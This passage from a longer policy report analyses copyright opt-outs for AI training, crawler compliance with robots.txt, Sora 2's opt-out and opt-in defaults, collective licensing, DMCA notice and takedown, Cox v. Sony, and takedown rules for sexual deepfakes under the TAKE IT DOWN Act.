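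According to Cornelißen (2026), in *EuGH-Gutachten*, Maciej Szpunar, an Advocate General who advises the EU's Court of Justice, accepted in November 2026 that terms of use may be enough if current crawlers can reliably interpret them. The same sentence could therefore be insufficient for a copy made in 2021 but enough for one made today. The illustrator would have to prove what crawlers could interpret on the day one of them visited her site, so she is much safer with robots.txt.

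The crawler then has to read the reservation and obey it. If it doesn't, the illustrator has to find out for herself. Mark Nottingham, an engineer who works on internet standards, argues in *On Opting Out of Copyright* (2024) that an opt-out moves the burden of detection to her. Under ordinary copyright law she already has to look for misuse, but anyone who copies her work must show a licence if she challenges them. With an opt-out, she must also prove that she objected.

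It is hard for her to check whether a model was trained on her drawings because she can't search a finished model for them. The EU's AI Act requires developers of general-purpose models to publish a summary of their training data, which Szpunar suggests owners can use to check. But a summary may name the large sources and leave out a small website, and Nottingham objects that owners still have to trust what the developer tells them.

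Proving the reservation can be just as hard. Suppose a web archive saved the illustrator's robots.txt on 1 March and 1 April, with the reservation in place both times. The developer can still claim that it was missing when its crawler visited on 14 March, and she would have to show that it was in place the whole time. A legislature could largely solve this by requiring developers to store, with each page, the robots.txt file their crawler fetched, and by putting the burden of proof on a developer that has no record. The crawler has to read the file anyway, so storing it would cost little.

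That wouldn't help with copies elsewhere. A customer may post one of her prints on a forum, a shop that sells her work may forget to block crawlers, and a pirate site has no reason to block them. She could put the reservation in the image file's metadata, but websites often strip metadata to make pictures load faster or protect privacy.

A drafter has to decide whether an opt-out covers a work or a location. In the UK consultation, many owners wanted one opt-out to cover every copy of a work. AI developers preferred signals attached to a location, because a crawler can read those when it collects the page. To honour an opt-out for a work, a developer must recognise copies of it, perhaps by comparing each image with a public register. Creative Commons' *Key Issues* (2026) proposes an EU register of opt-outs and a common standard for expressing them. Small owners would benefit most, but they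 would still have to know that the register existed.

Another dispute is over when owners may object. OpenAI told the UK government that if owners could object at any time, each new training run would require fresh legal checks, followed by removal and retraining. A rule could avoid retraining old models by applying each objection only to later runs. But the illustrator's drawings would then remain in any model already trained on them, which is a strong reason to notify owners before a new kind of use begins.

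### Whether crawlers obey

Compliance with robots.txt is voluntary unless a law or contract requires it. The big developers that signed the EU's code of practice in 2025 promised to use crawlers that follow robots.txt. Cornelißen reports that OpenAI, Google and Microsoft also intend to respect a new common robots.txt signal against training. The signal covers only training, so a chatbot could still fetch an opted-out page to answer a user's question.

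Measurements suggest that AI bots don't always obey robots.txt. TollBit, a company that helps publishers charge AI crawlers, reported that the share of AI bot requests ignoring robots.txt on its customers' sites rose from 3.3% in late 2024 to about 13% in the second quarter of 2025. TollBit profits from concern about scraping, and its figures include bots that fetch a page because a user has just asked about it. Some companies say robots.txt doesn't apply to those bots, so the 13% doesn't measure how often developers ignore reservations when they collect training data.

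Taein Kim and colleagues had less of a commercial interest. In *Scrapers Selectively Respect robots.txt Directives* (2025), they used 40 days of an institution's server logs to compare how bots behaved under different instructions. Bots were less likely to comply with stricter instructions, and some kinds, including AI search crawlers, rarely checked the file. The researchers could follow particular companies only through bots that identified themselves. Both they and the illustrator would find it harder to catch a crawler that disguises itself as an ordinary visitor.

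### Sora 2's two defaults

When OpenAI's video app Sora 2 opened on 30 September 2025, its default was opt-out for copyrighted characters and opt-in for living people. Users could put a character into videos unless its owner objected. In *OpenAI's “Sora” Sparks Copyright and Fair Use Debate*, Barkin describes a video that placed Ronald McDonald in an episode of the dating show *Love Is Blind*. Owners couldn't opt out a whole catalogue, and had to ask OpenAI to block specific characters or flag particular videos. Users who wanted to appear in videos themselves recorded a "cameo" and chose who could use it.

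OpenAI had told studios and talent agencies about the policy, but smaller creators may not have heard of it. The Motion Picture Association, which represents the big studios, said that preventing infringement was OpenAI's responsibility, not the owners'. Three days after the launch, chief executive Sam Altman said characters would also move to an opt-in system. OpenAI's top lawyer, Che Chang, told Bloomberg Law that the company had consulted owners before and after the release, and denied that the original policy was a publicity stunt (*OpenAI Legal Chief Moves Nimbly When Copyright Backlash Hits*, 2025).

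Three days is very quick, but the owners had unusual advantages. Their characters appeared in a public feed where anyone could recognise them, and they had lawyers, a trade association and lawsuits under way against other AI companies. An illustrator whose drawings are used out of sight in a training set has none of these advantages. The episode is therefore good evidence that organised owners can reverse a default they dislike, but only weak evidence that individuals can do the same.

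Sora's opt-in rule for people's likenesses also had gaps. In its first weeks, Sora produced the actor Bryan Cranston's face and voice without his consent, and OpenAI strengthened its safeguards after he complained to his union. The rule did not cover dead celebrities, and OpenAI paused videos of Martin Luther King Jr. only after his estate objected.

The move to opt-in led to a licence. In December 2025 Disney agreed to let Sora users generate more than 200 of its characters and to invest $1 billion in OpenAI. The arrangement ended because Sora closed. OpenAI's *Sora 2 is here* (2025) now carries a notice that the product has been unavailable since 26 April 2026. *消息称 OpenAI 计划“复活”Sora* (杨, 2026) reports that OpenAI also ended the Disney deal and by October was negotiating to pass Sora to a film-tools start-up co-founded by the producer Jeffrey Katzenberg. It was not clear whether the start-up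 would get the model itself.

The Information's *OpenAI's Plan To Revive Sora* attributes Sora's closure to a wider cull of side projects that used a lot of server capacity, so it would be wrong to blame the closure on asking permission. Disney kept licensing its work, and in August 2026 it agreed to let TikTok creators use material from hundreds of its films, according to 毕 (2026), in *Sora关门、TikTok开门，迪士尼IP授权“换轨”*.

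### Asking everyone, or asking nobody

The main argument for an opt-out default is the cost of asking permission. Models learn from billions of works, and spending $1 per work to seek permission for a billion of them would cost a developer $1 billion before it paid for any licences. Many are orphan works, whose owners are unknown or untraceable. For these, an opt-in default amounts to a ban, even if the owner died long ago and no heir would object. In *The Battle for Data*, a policy brief that Meta paid for, Biga (2026) argues that an opt-out default avoids these costs and lets owners keep control, provided that opt-outs are standardised and machine-readable.

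Supporters of opt-out also worry that a few owners would refuse permission. Losing a single picture hardly matters, since one image among billions has little influence on the model. A refusal matters more when the owner has a huge catalogue, or most of the good writing in a small language. Such an owner could demand a high price or refuse altogether, and a country might end up with AI systems that handle its language badly. An opt-out doesn't solve this, though, because these owners are the most likely to use it.

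The UK government couldn't say which of two outcomes was more likely under an opt-out. Many owners might object, in which case developers would still need licences and little would change, or few might object because doing so was difficult, in which case the rule would work almost like an exception with no opt-out. Several developers of large models opposed the proposal because they expected the exception to have little effect if objecting became easy. That suggests much of the exception's value to them would come from owners who want to object but don't manage to.

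Both outcomes may occur at once, for different owners. *Consent in Crisis* (Longpre et al., 2024) examined C4, a collection of web text that developers often use for training. Restrictions in robots.txt covered about 5% of all its text, but at least 28% of the text from its most important and actively maintained sources. Big publishers had objected, but the owners of most of the text had not. Some of those owners don't mind and others have never heard of robots.txt, but the figures don't show how many are in each group.

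The case for opt-in begins with the owners who don't object. Individual creators told the UK government that they were the least likely to reserve their rights and the most exposed to competition from AI. Owners also argued that licences would be harder to sell if they were "competing with free". Some licensing already happens under current UK law. The Independent Publishers' Guild said that 39% of its members had licensed content to AI companies or were discussing it. But the Creators' Rights Alliance said that few deals had benefited individual creators, and that even getting large AI companies to talk was hard.

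The difficulty of asking permission also depends on what the developer wants to do. OpenAI knew who owned Disney's characters before it let users generate them, and could block their names until it had a deal. Difficulty is therefore a much weaker argument for opt-out with recognisable characters and faces than with huge numbers of anonymous web pages. A rule could reasonably apply an opt-out to training and an opt-in to outputs that reproduce someone's character or likeness, although it would then rely on filters, which make mistakes.

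### Paying owners through a collective

Collective licensing is meant to address both sides' concerns. A collecting society negotiates one licence for many owners and divides the money between them, as music societies do with radio stations, so the developer deals with one organisation instead of millions of people. In the extended version, which Nordic countries have long used for other kinds of copying, the licence also covers owners who never joined, unless they opt out. Developers can therefore still use the work of owners who say nothing, but those owners are paid.

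Open Future's *Sharing the Value of AI training* (2026) argues for a collective payment scheme on the ground that individual licences can't cover most works in a training set. Deals tend to be between the largest developers and the largest owners. Pasquale and Sun's *Consent and Compensation* (2024) proposes combining an opt-out with a levy on AI providers. A central authority would share the levy among owners whose works the providers used without a licence. The opt-out is a weak remedy for the detection burden, because owners could use it only after documenting an infringement. An Indian government paper of December 2025 goes further, proposing a compulsory licence under which developers must pay and owners of lawfully accessible works can't refuse.

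The payments may disappoint owners. If a levy raised $500 million a year and split it equally among five billion works, an owner would get 10 cents per work. The illustrator would receive $200 a year for 2,000 drawings, less the society's costs. Paying more for works that contributed more would be fairer, but someone would have to measure each work's contribution. The society would also need to know which works the developer had used, so the scheme depends on the same records that owners need to enforce an opt-out.

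Collective payment works best when owners mainly want money. It helps a novelist much less if she doesn't want a machine to imitate her at any price, unless she keeps the right to refuse. It would also be a poor remedy for Ruth, who doesn't want to be paid 10 cents for a fake nude.

### The law on training in late 2026

The EU's top court has not yet ruled on whether Article 4 covers AI training. Its first case on generative AI began when Like Company, a Hungarian publisher, sued Google over the Gemini chatbot. In *Like Company v Google Ireland Limited* (2026), Szpunar advised the Court not to answer the questions about training, partly because nothing showed that Gemini had trained on the publisher's articles. The publisher faced the problem that Nottingham describes.

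Advocate General Szpunar considered training generally lawful under Article 4, according to the Court of Justice of the European Union's press release on his opinion, *Conclusiones del Abogado General ante el Tribunal de Justicia* (2026). Developers must still respect rightsholders' reservations and may not take works from obvious pirate sites or break through technical barriers. Szpunar was stricter about chatbots that fetch news articles to answer questions. They may infringe a publisher's rights if they bypass a paywall or reuse an article's wording so closely that readers no longer need the original. The provider would be responsible if such copying were inherent in its business model or if it had no credible and effective measures against it.

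The opinion doesn't bind the judges, who have only begun their deliberations. In *The first AI opinion and the bargaining position it assumes*, Schrepel (2026) criticises the opinion for assuming that publishers can bargain with companies like Google, which no competition authority has found. If publishers can't bargain, a right to opt out may give them little, because they could not use a refusal to negotiate a paid licence.

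EU legislators may change the rule soon. The European Parliament called for new rules in March 2026 (Euronews, *EU Parliament votes for ‘permanent’ fix for AI copyright*, 2026), and the European Commission's consultation on copyright and AI closed on 3 November. Technology companies are resisting one likely reform. *Copyright & AI* (Wham, 2026), written for an industry group's website, urges the Commission not to impose flawed opt-out methods and to support international standards instead.

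German law contains the same opt-out, and the Hamburg courts have applied it to the copying needed to build a training dataset. But in November 2025 a Munich court ruled for GEMA, a music collecting society, against OpenAI. ChatGPT had reproduced song lyrics almost word for word, and the court took this as evidence that the model had memorised them. It held that storing the lyrics in the model was itself copying, which the mining exception did not cover. Under that first-instance ruling, a developer may lawfully copy a song for training and still infringe copyright if the model retains it. The owner can detect retention more easily than copying for training, by asking the chatbot for the lyrics.

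The United Kingdom has no general copyright exception for commercial AI training. A developer that copies protected works there needs a licence unless a narrow exception applies, such as the one for non-commercial research. This opt-in default has limited reach in practice. Large developers told the government that they train abroad, usually in the United States, where they rely on the disputed defence of fair use.

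Getty Images, a picture agency, tried to close that gap by arguing that Stability AI's image model was an infringing copy when it entered the UK. The High Court rejected the claim in 2025 because it had no evidence that the model contained Getty's pictures, but it accepted that a model trained abroad could in principle be an infringing copy if it did contain them. Getty has taken the case to the Court of Appeal, as Pinsent Masons' *Why Getty's appeal won't address all UK AI copyright questions* explains.

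The British government originally wanted an opt-out like the EU's. In March 2026 it said that this was no longer its preferred option and that it would gather more evidence. In August, replying to a petition (Phelan, *Protect creators' rights*), it said it would not change copyright law unless it was confident that the changes were workable. Meanwhile, it has promised a review of the tools that let creators control their work online. On 13 October the chair of a parliamentary committee wrote to ministers to ask when the review would appear and which minister was now responsible for the policy (House of Commons, *AI and copyright*, 2026).

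## Notice and takedown in copyright law

An illustrator who opts out of crawling may still find her drawings on a stranger's website. She can sue the stranger, but he may be anonymous or abroad, and a lawsuit can easily cost more than the drawings earn. She might also try to sue the company that hosts the site, a possibility that worried internet companies in the 1990s. Copyright owners worried that copying would become so easy that they couldn't control it. Congress responded in 1998 with the Digital Millennium Copyright Act (DMCA), which gave owners a way to get copies removed without going to court and gave online services a safe harbour from damages for their users' copying.

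The safe harbour matters because copyright damages can be enormous. An owner who registered a work in time can ask for $750 to $30,000 per work without proving any loss, or up to $150,000 if the infringement was wilful (Congressional Research Service, *Supreme Court Limits Secondary Copyright Liability for Internet Service Providers*, 2026). A service liable for 1,000 songs could owe $30 million even if the infringement wasn't wilful.

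The conditions are in Section 512 of Title 17 of the U.S. Code. They differ for internet providers, search engines and hosts such as video sites, and hosts have the most duties.

### From notice to removal

An illustrator whose work is copied online has to find the copy herself. Congress gave copyright owners this job because they know what they own, while a host can't readily tell which uploads are copyrighted. The illustrator spends her own time searching, whereas a film studio pays a specialist firm to search with software.

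She then sends a notice to the agent that the host has registered with the U.S. Copyright Office. In it, she must identify her drawing, the copy and the copy's location, and give her contact details. She must also state that the notice is accurate and that she believes in good faith that the use is unauthorised. She risks a perjury charge only if she falsely claims to own the copyright or to act for its owner, so an owner who names the wrong file or a lawful parody hasn't committed perjury.

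Senders of takedown requests have little reason to check them. If a firm sends 100,000 requests a week and a person could check each one for 50 cents, checking would cost $50,000 a week. It might spare 4,000 people a wrongful removal, but none of them is the firm's client.

The host must remove the copy "expeditiously", which the statute doesn't define in hours or days. It may examine the claim first, but that rarely makes financial sense. For example, if a video earns the host $2 a year and keeping it could lead to a $30,000 award, the host should keep it only if the chance of that award is below 1 in 15,000, and a lawyer's opinion would cost more than the video earns. A host that removes lawful material in good faith is also protected from a suit by the user, as long as it tells the user and follows the procedure for contesting removals. The host therefore saves money by skipping review,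 and any mistaken removals harm the user instead of the host.

### Contesting a removal

The user can reply with a counter-notice, which must give their name, address and telephone number and accept that the owner can sue them in federal court. The user must also declare, under penalty of perjury, that they believe in good faith that the material was removed by mistake. They therefore risk perjury over the substance of the dispute, which the sender of the original notice did not. The host forwards the counter-notice to the owner and must restore the material 10 to 14 business days after receiving it, unless the owner has sued by then.

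Material may no longer be useful by the time it is restored after a counter-notice. YouTube took down several of John McCain's campaign advertisements in October 2008, weeks before the presidential election. Even if a counter-notice had succeeded, the advertisements would have stayed offline for much of the time that remained.

Owners also dislike the procedure, because a pirate who is willing to lie can get his copy restored, and the owner must then file an expensive lawsuit or let the copy stay up. *Separating Fact from Fiction in the Notice and Takedown Debate* (Madigan and Hartline, 2016) argues that the procedure favours users. It certainly favours users whom American courts can't reach, but an honest user in the United States has more to fear from giving a hostile company his address.

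Under Section 512, anyone who "knowingly" makes a materially false claim in a notice or counter-notice must pay for the damage it causes, including legal fees. This usually doesn't cover careless senders, because they don't know that their claims are false. In *Lenz v. Universal*, a federal appeals court held that senders must consider fair use, the American doctrine that allows some unlicensed copying, before they demand removal. But they only have to form an honest opinion, which may be wrong. The sums at stake are also unequal. A user who loses $40 of advertising income to a false notice can recover $40 and costs, while a host that ignores a valid notice risks up to $150,000.

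Finally, a service must have, and reasonably implement, a policy of closing the accounts of repeat infringers "in appropriate circumstances". The statute defines neither "repeat infringer" nor the appropriate circumstances. A service can keep paying customers by applying its policy loosely. If it applies the policy strictly, it may close accounts over untested accusations, which gives copyright owners another reason to send notices freely.

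### Why a service may prefer not to look

A host doesn't have to monitor its service to keep the safe harbour, but it can lose protection if it learns of an infringing file and doesn't remove it promptly. The host may have actual knowledge, meaning that it knows the file infringes, or "red flag" knowledge, meaning that it is aware of facts that make the infringement apparent, as when an employee opens a complete copy of a film that is still in cinemas.

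These rules can penalise a host for checking uploads for infringement. Suppose a moderator finds 100 obviously infringing files in a day's uploads, and the host promptly removes 95 but accidentally leaves up the other five. The host could lose the safe harbour for those five because it knew about them. If it had employed no moderator, the safe harbour would have covered all 100 until owners reported them.

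Courts have narrowed the knowledge rule without removing this problem. In *Viacom v. YouTube* (2012), an appeals court held that the rule applies only when a service knows of specific infringing items, not when it is just generally aware that its site is full of them. This protects a host that suspects widespread infringement without checking for it, but not one whose moderator has opened an infringing file. However, the court added that deliberately avoiding knowledge of specific items can count as having it.

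In *UMG v. Veoh*, another appeals court refused to make a video site use its filter to block new copies of material the site had already removed. Owners must therefore find each new copy and send a fresh notice for it, even though a user can repost a file in a minute.

Some services search for infringing material without being required to. YouTube's Content ID, for example, compares uploads with files that copyright owners supply. Lawsuits and negotiations with large owners gave such services reasons to filter that the statute did not. A drafter who wants smaller services to search too could make protection depend on whether a service has a reasonable process for finding and removing material, so that it doesn't lose protection over a mislaid file.

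### What notices look like in practice

*Notice and Takedown in Everyday Practice* (Urban, Karaganis and Schofield, 2016) provides the fullest evidence on how this system works. It contains an interview study and two studies of actual takedown requests. A 2017 revision added two appendices and minor corrections.

The researchers approached 29 online services and six major senders of notices for the interviews and surveys, according to *Urban, Karaganis and Schofield (2017a)*, an entry in Copyright Evidence's database of copyright research. Most of the services received few notices and had people read them. Others received hundreds of thousands or millions a year and processed them automatically. Some had gone beyond what the law requires by filtering uploads or letting trusted copyright owners remove material directly.

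Most services said they removed material when they were unsure about a claim, and four removed everything that senders asked them to. One had a rigorous board to review borderline notices, but still described rejecting a notice as "betting the company". These are the services' own accounts, and services have an interest in making the law's penalties sound frightening, but the statute's incentives would lead one to expect this behaviour.

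For the second study, the researchers drew a random sample from the more than 108 million requests in a public archive from May to October 2013. Reviewers read 1,826 requests by hand. In 4.2% of them, the material was clearly not the work the sender claimed. One request about a song by the singer Usher, for instance, pointed to the film *House of Usher*. Altogether, 28.4% of requests raised questions about their validity.

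The third study covered 1,732 requests about Google Image Search, and 70.2% were questionable. One person sent more than half of them, and none of her requests concerned copyright. Excluding her requests, 36.8% were questionable.

| Share of requests with each problem | All services (nearly all Google Web Search) | Google Image Search, without the one prolific sender |
|---|---|---|
| Any question about validity | 28.4% | 36.8% |
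| Work or copy poorly identified | 15.4% | 2.9% |
| Possible fair use | 7.3% | 11.6% |
| Complaint not about copyright | 2.3% | 15.1% |

Much of the difference comes from who sent the requests. Software sent nearly all the Web Search requests, mostly for music, film and pornography companies, and these requests often didn't specify precisely what had been copied. The Image Search requests came mainly from individuals and small businesses, who more often misunderstood what copyright covers. In TorrentFreak's *28% of Piracy Takedown Requests Are “Questionable”*, Joe Karaganis, one of the researchers, says that people make more mistakes than software, but that software sends too many requests for anyone to review. A rule for AI harms would probably lead to both kinds of report, and checks designed for one would miss many errors in the other.

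A questionable request may still be valid, since a remix may not be fair use and a vaguely worded notice may still concern a pirated film. The 4.2% is a better measure of clear error, and would be about 4.5 million of all 108 million requests. Urban and colleagues give a range of 2 million to 7 million, which is wider than necessary because it uses the margin of error for a share near 50%. A random sample of this size gives a range of roughly 3.6 million to 5.5 million for a share of 4.2%.

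Many of these requests probably succeeded, since Google complied with 97.5% of takedown requests overall. If that rate applied here, Google refused at most 2.5% of all requests, so it accepted at least 1.7% that clearly named the wrong material, or about 1.8 million in six months. The damage may have been modest, since more than two-thirds of the Web Search requests concerned file-sharing sites, where the wrong link may have led to another pirated file. But Image Search requests more often affected blogs, social media and personal websites.

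### Objections to the studies

Madigan and Hartline mainly object that more than 99.9% of the requests went to Google, and almost all of those to its search engine. Removing a search result leaves the file online, and a search engine has no uploader to notify. The data therefore provide little information about sites that host what users post. Nova Southeastern University's *Google Funded Study Concludes Google Needs More Legal Protection* adds that Google helped pay for the research, and that the researchers interviewed nobody whose material a service had removed.

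Urban and colleagues had anticipated the first objection. They wrote that the Google requests "cannot be extrapolated to the entire world of notice sending", and used the interviews partly to cover other services. They also said that their funders had no say in the methods or results. On accuracy, they argued that their figures were probably too low, because reviewers couldn't see the disputed material in 26% of the Web Search cases and generally assumed that the sender was right.

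The objection about Google limits where the error rates apply, but it doesn't make them wrong for Google. Madigan and Hartline also object that the studies measure whether requests were accurate, not whether notice and takedown reduces piracy, and this criticism is harder to answer. Even if every notice were accurate, most copies could stay online because owners never find them or users post them again.

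### How rarely users object

In the interviews, only one respondent, among services and owners alike, reported receiving more than a handful of counter-notices a year. Many received none, including some large services that handled thousands of notices. One owner had sent Google nearly 9,000 notices in two years and received seven counter-notices. Two exposed the owner's errors, and five came from Russian or Ukrainian file-sharing sites that expected never to be sued.

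If 4.2% of those 9,000 notices had named the wrong material, about 380 would have been mistaken, more than 50 times the number of counter-notices. The comparison is rough, because that error rate comes from other senders and search engines don't have to offer counter-notices. There may also be other reasons why so few users objected. Many know that they copied the work, and Nova Southeastern University notes that posting a file again is easier than filling in a form. But services also described users who were too frightened to object. One service knew of cases in which allegedly abusive ex-husbands had filed copyright complaints to obtain a woman's current address.

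The figures are a decade old and don't show how many silent users had a good case. Still, they mean that a service can't treat a low rate of objections as proof that its removals are accurate. An AI company would have the same problem if it judged its refusals by counting complaints.

### Cox v. Sony

An internet provider can't take a song off a customer's computer, so copyright owners wanted providers to act on notices by disconnecting repeat infringers. The U.S. Supreme Court's decision in *Cox Communications, Inc. v. Sony Music Entertainment* (2026) sharply reduced the legal pressure on providers to disconnect them.

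Cox provides internet access to about six million subscribers. Over roughly two years, a firm working for Sony and other music companies sent it 163,148 notices, each identifying a connection that someone had used to share music illegally. Cox sent warnings, then temporarily suspended connections, and considered closing an account after 13 notices. It closed 32 accounts for infringement in that period and hundreds of thousands for unpaid bills. Cox said its warnings and suspensions had ended 98% of the infringement identified. A court had already denied Cox the safe harbour because its policy on repeat infringers was inadequate.

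A jury found Cox liable for its customers' infringement of 10,017 works and awarded $1 billion, or nearly $100,000 per work. It found Cox liable both vicariously, which applies to a company that profits directly from infringement it has the right and ability to stop, and contributorily, which applies to a company that helps someone else infringe. In 2024 an appeals court rejected the finding of vicarious liability because Cox charged the same monthly fee whatever its customers did. The court upheld the finding of contributory liability, but set aside the $1 billion and ordered a new assessment of damages.

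In March 2026 the Supreme Court rejected the second ground as well. Justice Clarence Thomas wrote for seven justices that a provider is contributorily liable only if it intended its service to be used for infringement, so knowing about infringement and doing too little to stop it is not enough. A copyright owner can prove intent by showing either that the provider induced infringement or that the service is tailored to it, meaning that it has no substantial lawful use. The file-sharing companies in *Grokster* (2005) induced infringement by promoting their software as a way to copy music and films. Sony's Betamax video recorder was not tailored to infringement, the Court ruled in 1984, since people could lawfully record programmes to watch later. Neither kind of proof worked against Cox, which had discouraged piracy and sold internet access, a service with many lawful uses.

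Justice Sonia Sotomayor, joined by Justice Ketanji Brown Jackson, agreed that Cox should win but objected to the rule. Congress had offered providers a safe harbour from liability in return for reasonable steps against piracy. Providers that face no liability for ignoring piracy have no reason to take those steps. Under the new rule, Sotomayor wrote, a provider could safely sell a connection to a customer who says that his last provider cut him off for years of piracy. Cox's lawyer had conceded that the safe harbour would no longer benefit providers.

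Justice Sotomayor would have let copyright owners argue that an internet provider had aided and abetted infringement. Cox would still have won under her approach, because each notice identified only a connection, and the infringer might have been anyone in the household or a neighbour with the Wi-Fi password.

The majority answered that the DMCA creates defences and no new liability. The statute says that failing to qualify for the safe harbour must not count against a company's other defences. This is a good answer to the claim that the DMCA makes providers liable, but it doesn't address Sotomayor's point about incentives. Like the image service that wouldn't install a filter, a provider has a financial reason to take precautions only if they save it more in damages than they cost. *Cox* removed most of that saving, even though it left the statute unchanged.

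Hosts have more reason than internet providers to keep honouring notices, because copyright owners may still be able to sue them for vicarious liability, which doesn't require knowledge of the infringement. It is uncertain how many services will abandon the system, and the Congressional Research Service suggests that Congress could monitor this. Congress could also define contributory liability itself, or make some of the safe-harbour conditions compulsory. A legislature that wants a company to remove something can require removal, instead of offering protection from a liability that courts may later abolish.

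### Why takedown fits generated images poorly

A takedown notice identifies a particular file and its location. That works for a copy on a website, but an image model can produce new copies of a drawing without storing any. It can make a slightly different picture for each user, and the illustrator can't see pictures that users don't share.

Suppose a model makes 10,000 recognisable copies of an artist's best-known character in a month, and hosts remove the 100 that she finds and reports. That is 1% of the copies, and the model can make another 10,000 next month. Even copies that users keep private may cost her money if some of those users would otherwise have bought a print.

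She could use the model to generate a picture of the character herself and report it to the developer. The developer could then delete that picture from her account, but that wouldn't change the model. Closing the accounts of users who repeatedly request the character wouldn't change it either.

The safe harbour for hosts also fits poorly, because it covers infringement that results from storing material "at the direction of a user". It could plausibly protect a gallery where users post generated pictures, as it protects a video site. But if the illustrator complains that the company's system made the picture, her complaint is not about storage.

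Lawmakers could also require an AI developer that receives a notice to prevent similar pictures in future. That would go beyond what the court in *Veoh* was willing to require of a video site, and somebody would have to decide how similar is too similar. As with the upload filters that EU law encourages, mistakes would affect people who never saw a notice. If the system blocks a user's request for a lawful parody, the user has no removed file to identify in a counter-notice and may not know why the request was blocked.

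*Cox* makes it harder to hold a developer liable for its users' infringement. A general image generator, like a video recorder, has many lawful uses, so it is unlikely to count as tailored to infringement. A developer that advertised its model as a way to copy famous characters could still be liable for inducing infringement. A thousand notices about the same character would show that the developer knew about the copying, but under the majority's rule, knowledge isn't enough to make the developer liable.

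A developer that runs its own image service knows far more than Cox did, because it can link each request and picture to an account. Sotomayor would consider whether a company knew whom it was helping, so that knowledge might have mattered under her approach, but it matters much less under the majority's. It could also help a copyright owner prove vicarious liability, especially against a company that charges for each picture and so profits more directly from copying than Cox did from its flat fee.

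*Cox* concerns liability for other people's infringement, so it doesn't settle claims that a developer itself infringes. A copyright owner may claim that the developer infringed by copying works to train the model. Users take no part in that copying, and the main dispute in the United States is whether it is fair use. The owner may also claim that the developer makes an infringing copy whenever its model produces one. The developer can reply that the user made the copy by asking for it, as a person using a photocopier does. That reply is weaker if the user asked only for "a cartoon fox" and the model produced the illustrator's character.

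These claims would give developers a stronger reason to search their own models for copied works, because a direct infringer is liable even if it didn't know it was copying. The strength of that incentive would depend on how courts count the infringed works, since statutory damages apply per work, however many copies the infringer makes. A developer might owe at most $150,000 if its model reproduced one character a million times, but could owe up to $150 million if the model reproduced 1,000 characters once each.

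## Notice and removal for sexual deepfakes

Before 2025, no federal law required American platforms to remove a sexual picture because the person in it objected. Many platforms had their own rules against such pictures, and some victims used copyright notices instead. *Reporting Non-Consensual Intimate Media* (Qiwei, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) compared the two routes by reporting pictures to X through each.

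The researchers generated nude images of five women who don't exist, and used facial recognition and reverse image searches to check that none resembled a real person. They posted all five images from each of ten new accounts, for a total of 50 posts. They reported the posts from five accounts as copyright infringement and the rest under X's own ban on non-consensual nudity. They made each report in the name of the woman pictured and said she did not consent to the post.

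X removed all 25 posts in the copyright group within 25 hours, the first after about 13 hours, and temporarily suspended the accounts. In the nudity group, it removed no posts in three weeks, sent no reply and did not suspend the accounts, although its policy called for immediate and permanent suspension. X's written policy was harsher than copyright law, but X could ignore that policy at no cost, while ignoring a copyright notice could cost it a great deal of money.

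X handled the 25 reports in each group in batches, so they are weaker evidence than 25 separate decisions would be. It removed all the copies of one woman's picture within minutes of each other, so it may have made only about five decisions per group. If X removed 45% of the pictures reported as nudity, it would still reject all five about one time in 20. The audit therefore can't show that X ignored every nudity report, but the gap between the groups is too wide to attribute to chance.

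The groups also differed in more than the law behind them. X had rejected a short copyright notice in a trial run, so the final copyright reports contained more detail. X's nudity form asked for official identification, which an invented woman doesn't have, though X never wrote back to ask about it. X also already received more than 150,000 copyright notices a year, so it had staff and software for them. The law partly explains that last difference, since companies build such systems when ignoring notices is expensive.

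The audit covers one platform in 2024, and its posts drew about eight views each. X might have acted faster on a picture that thousands of people had seen or reported. The result is good evidence that a platform can neglect its own rules while obeying a law with penalties, but it doesn't show how common that is.

It also shows how little X checked. X removed all 25 pictures even though the researchers probably had no copyright in them, since American law generally grants none for a picture that an AI system made without a human author.

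### Why copyright suits victims badly

The copyright in a photograph normally belongs to whoever took it. A woman who photographed herself can send a copyright notice, but one whose boyfriend took the picture usually can't, and he may be the person who posted it. If a friend took Ruth's holiday photograph, the friend would have to send the notice and claim that the fake nude infringes the copyright in the original. Ruth's objection that she never agreed to appear naked isn't grounds for a copyright notice.

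X's copyright form also required the sender's street address and a link to the original picture. X passed the sender's details to the person who had posted the copy, so a stalking victim may reasonably prefer to leave the picture up. She can pay a service to send notices for her, but many victims can't afford one.

In trial runs, Qiwei and colleagues also found that a successful copyright report left identical pictures online, even those posted by the same account. Some copyright scholars object to using copyright to protect sexual privacy at all, because it exists to encourage people to create and publish, and they fear that stretching it would distort it.

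### Who finds out, and who reports

One in eight American adults has had intimate material shared without consent or been threatened with its release, according to research by the Cyber Civil Rights Initiative that Qiwei and colleagues cite. The true share is probably higher, because people can report only pictures they have found. This problem is worse for AI-made pictures, because a woman who has never taken a nude photograph has no reason to suspect that one is circulating.

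The same gap makes reporting rates from surveys too high. In the invented reporting-chain example, a survey would put the reporting rate at 30%, but platforms would receive reports of only 15% of the pictures.

Victims who do find out often learn from a friend, a stranger or a casual search. To report the picture, they have to return to the site, look at the picture again and work out which form to use, and some sites offer no way to make contact. They may then wait for months. Many find this process traumatic, and some avoid reporting from their main account. Victims who expect the platform to ignore them, as X ignored the audit's nudity reports, have little reason to report the picture.

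Reliable removal could therefore encourage reporting. In the same example, honouring every report raised the share of harm averted to only 6%, but the share would be 12% if, as a result, twice as many of the victims who knew about their pictures also reported them.

### How the Take It Down Act works

The *TAKE IT DOWN Act* (2025) gave victims a right of their own. It also made it a crime, subject to several conditions, to knowingly publish intimate pictures of identifiable people without their consent. The maximum sentence is two years in prison when the victim is an adult and three when the victim is a child. The criminal provisions took effect in May 2025 and cover AI-made pictures that a reasonable person couldn't tell from real ones. Someone who makes a fake nude without publishing it doesn't commit this offence, although threatening to publish one can also be a crime.

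A separate part of the law requires platforms to remove non-consensual intimate pictures on request. Since 19 May 2026, it has applied to websites and apps that serve the public and mainly carry what users post, and to any that regularly publish such pictures. Email and broadband providers are exempt.

Only the person in the picture, or someone she authorises, can make a request. It must be in writing and contain:

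- her signature or her representative's
- enough information for the platform to find the picture
- a brief statement that she believes in good faith that she did not consent to its publication, with any information that helps to show this
- contact details

She doesn't need to own the photograph or know who posted it. The FTC's guide for businesses says that she doesn't need an account on the platform either. (The FTC is the Federal Trade Commission, the American consumer-protection agency that enforces this part of the Act.)

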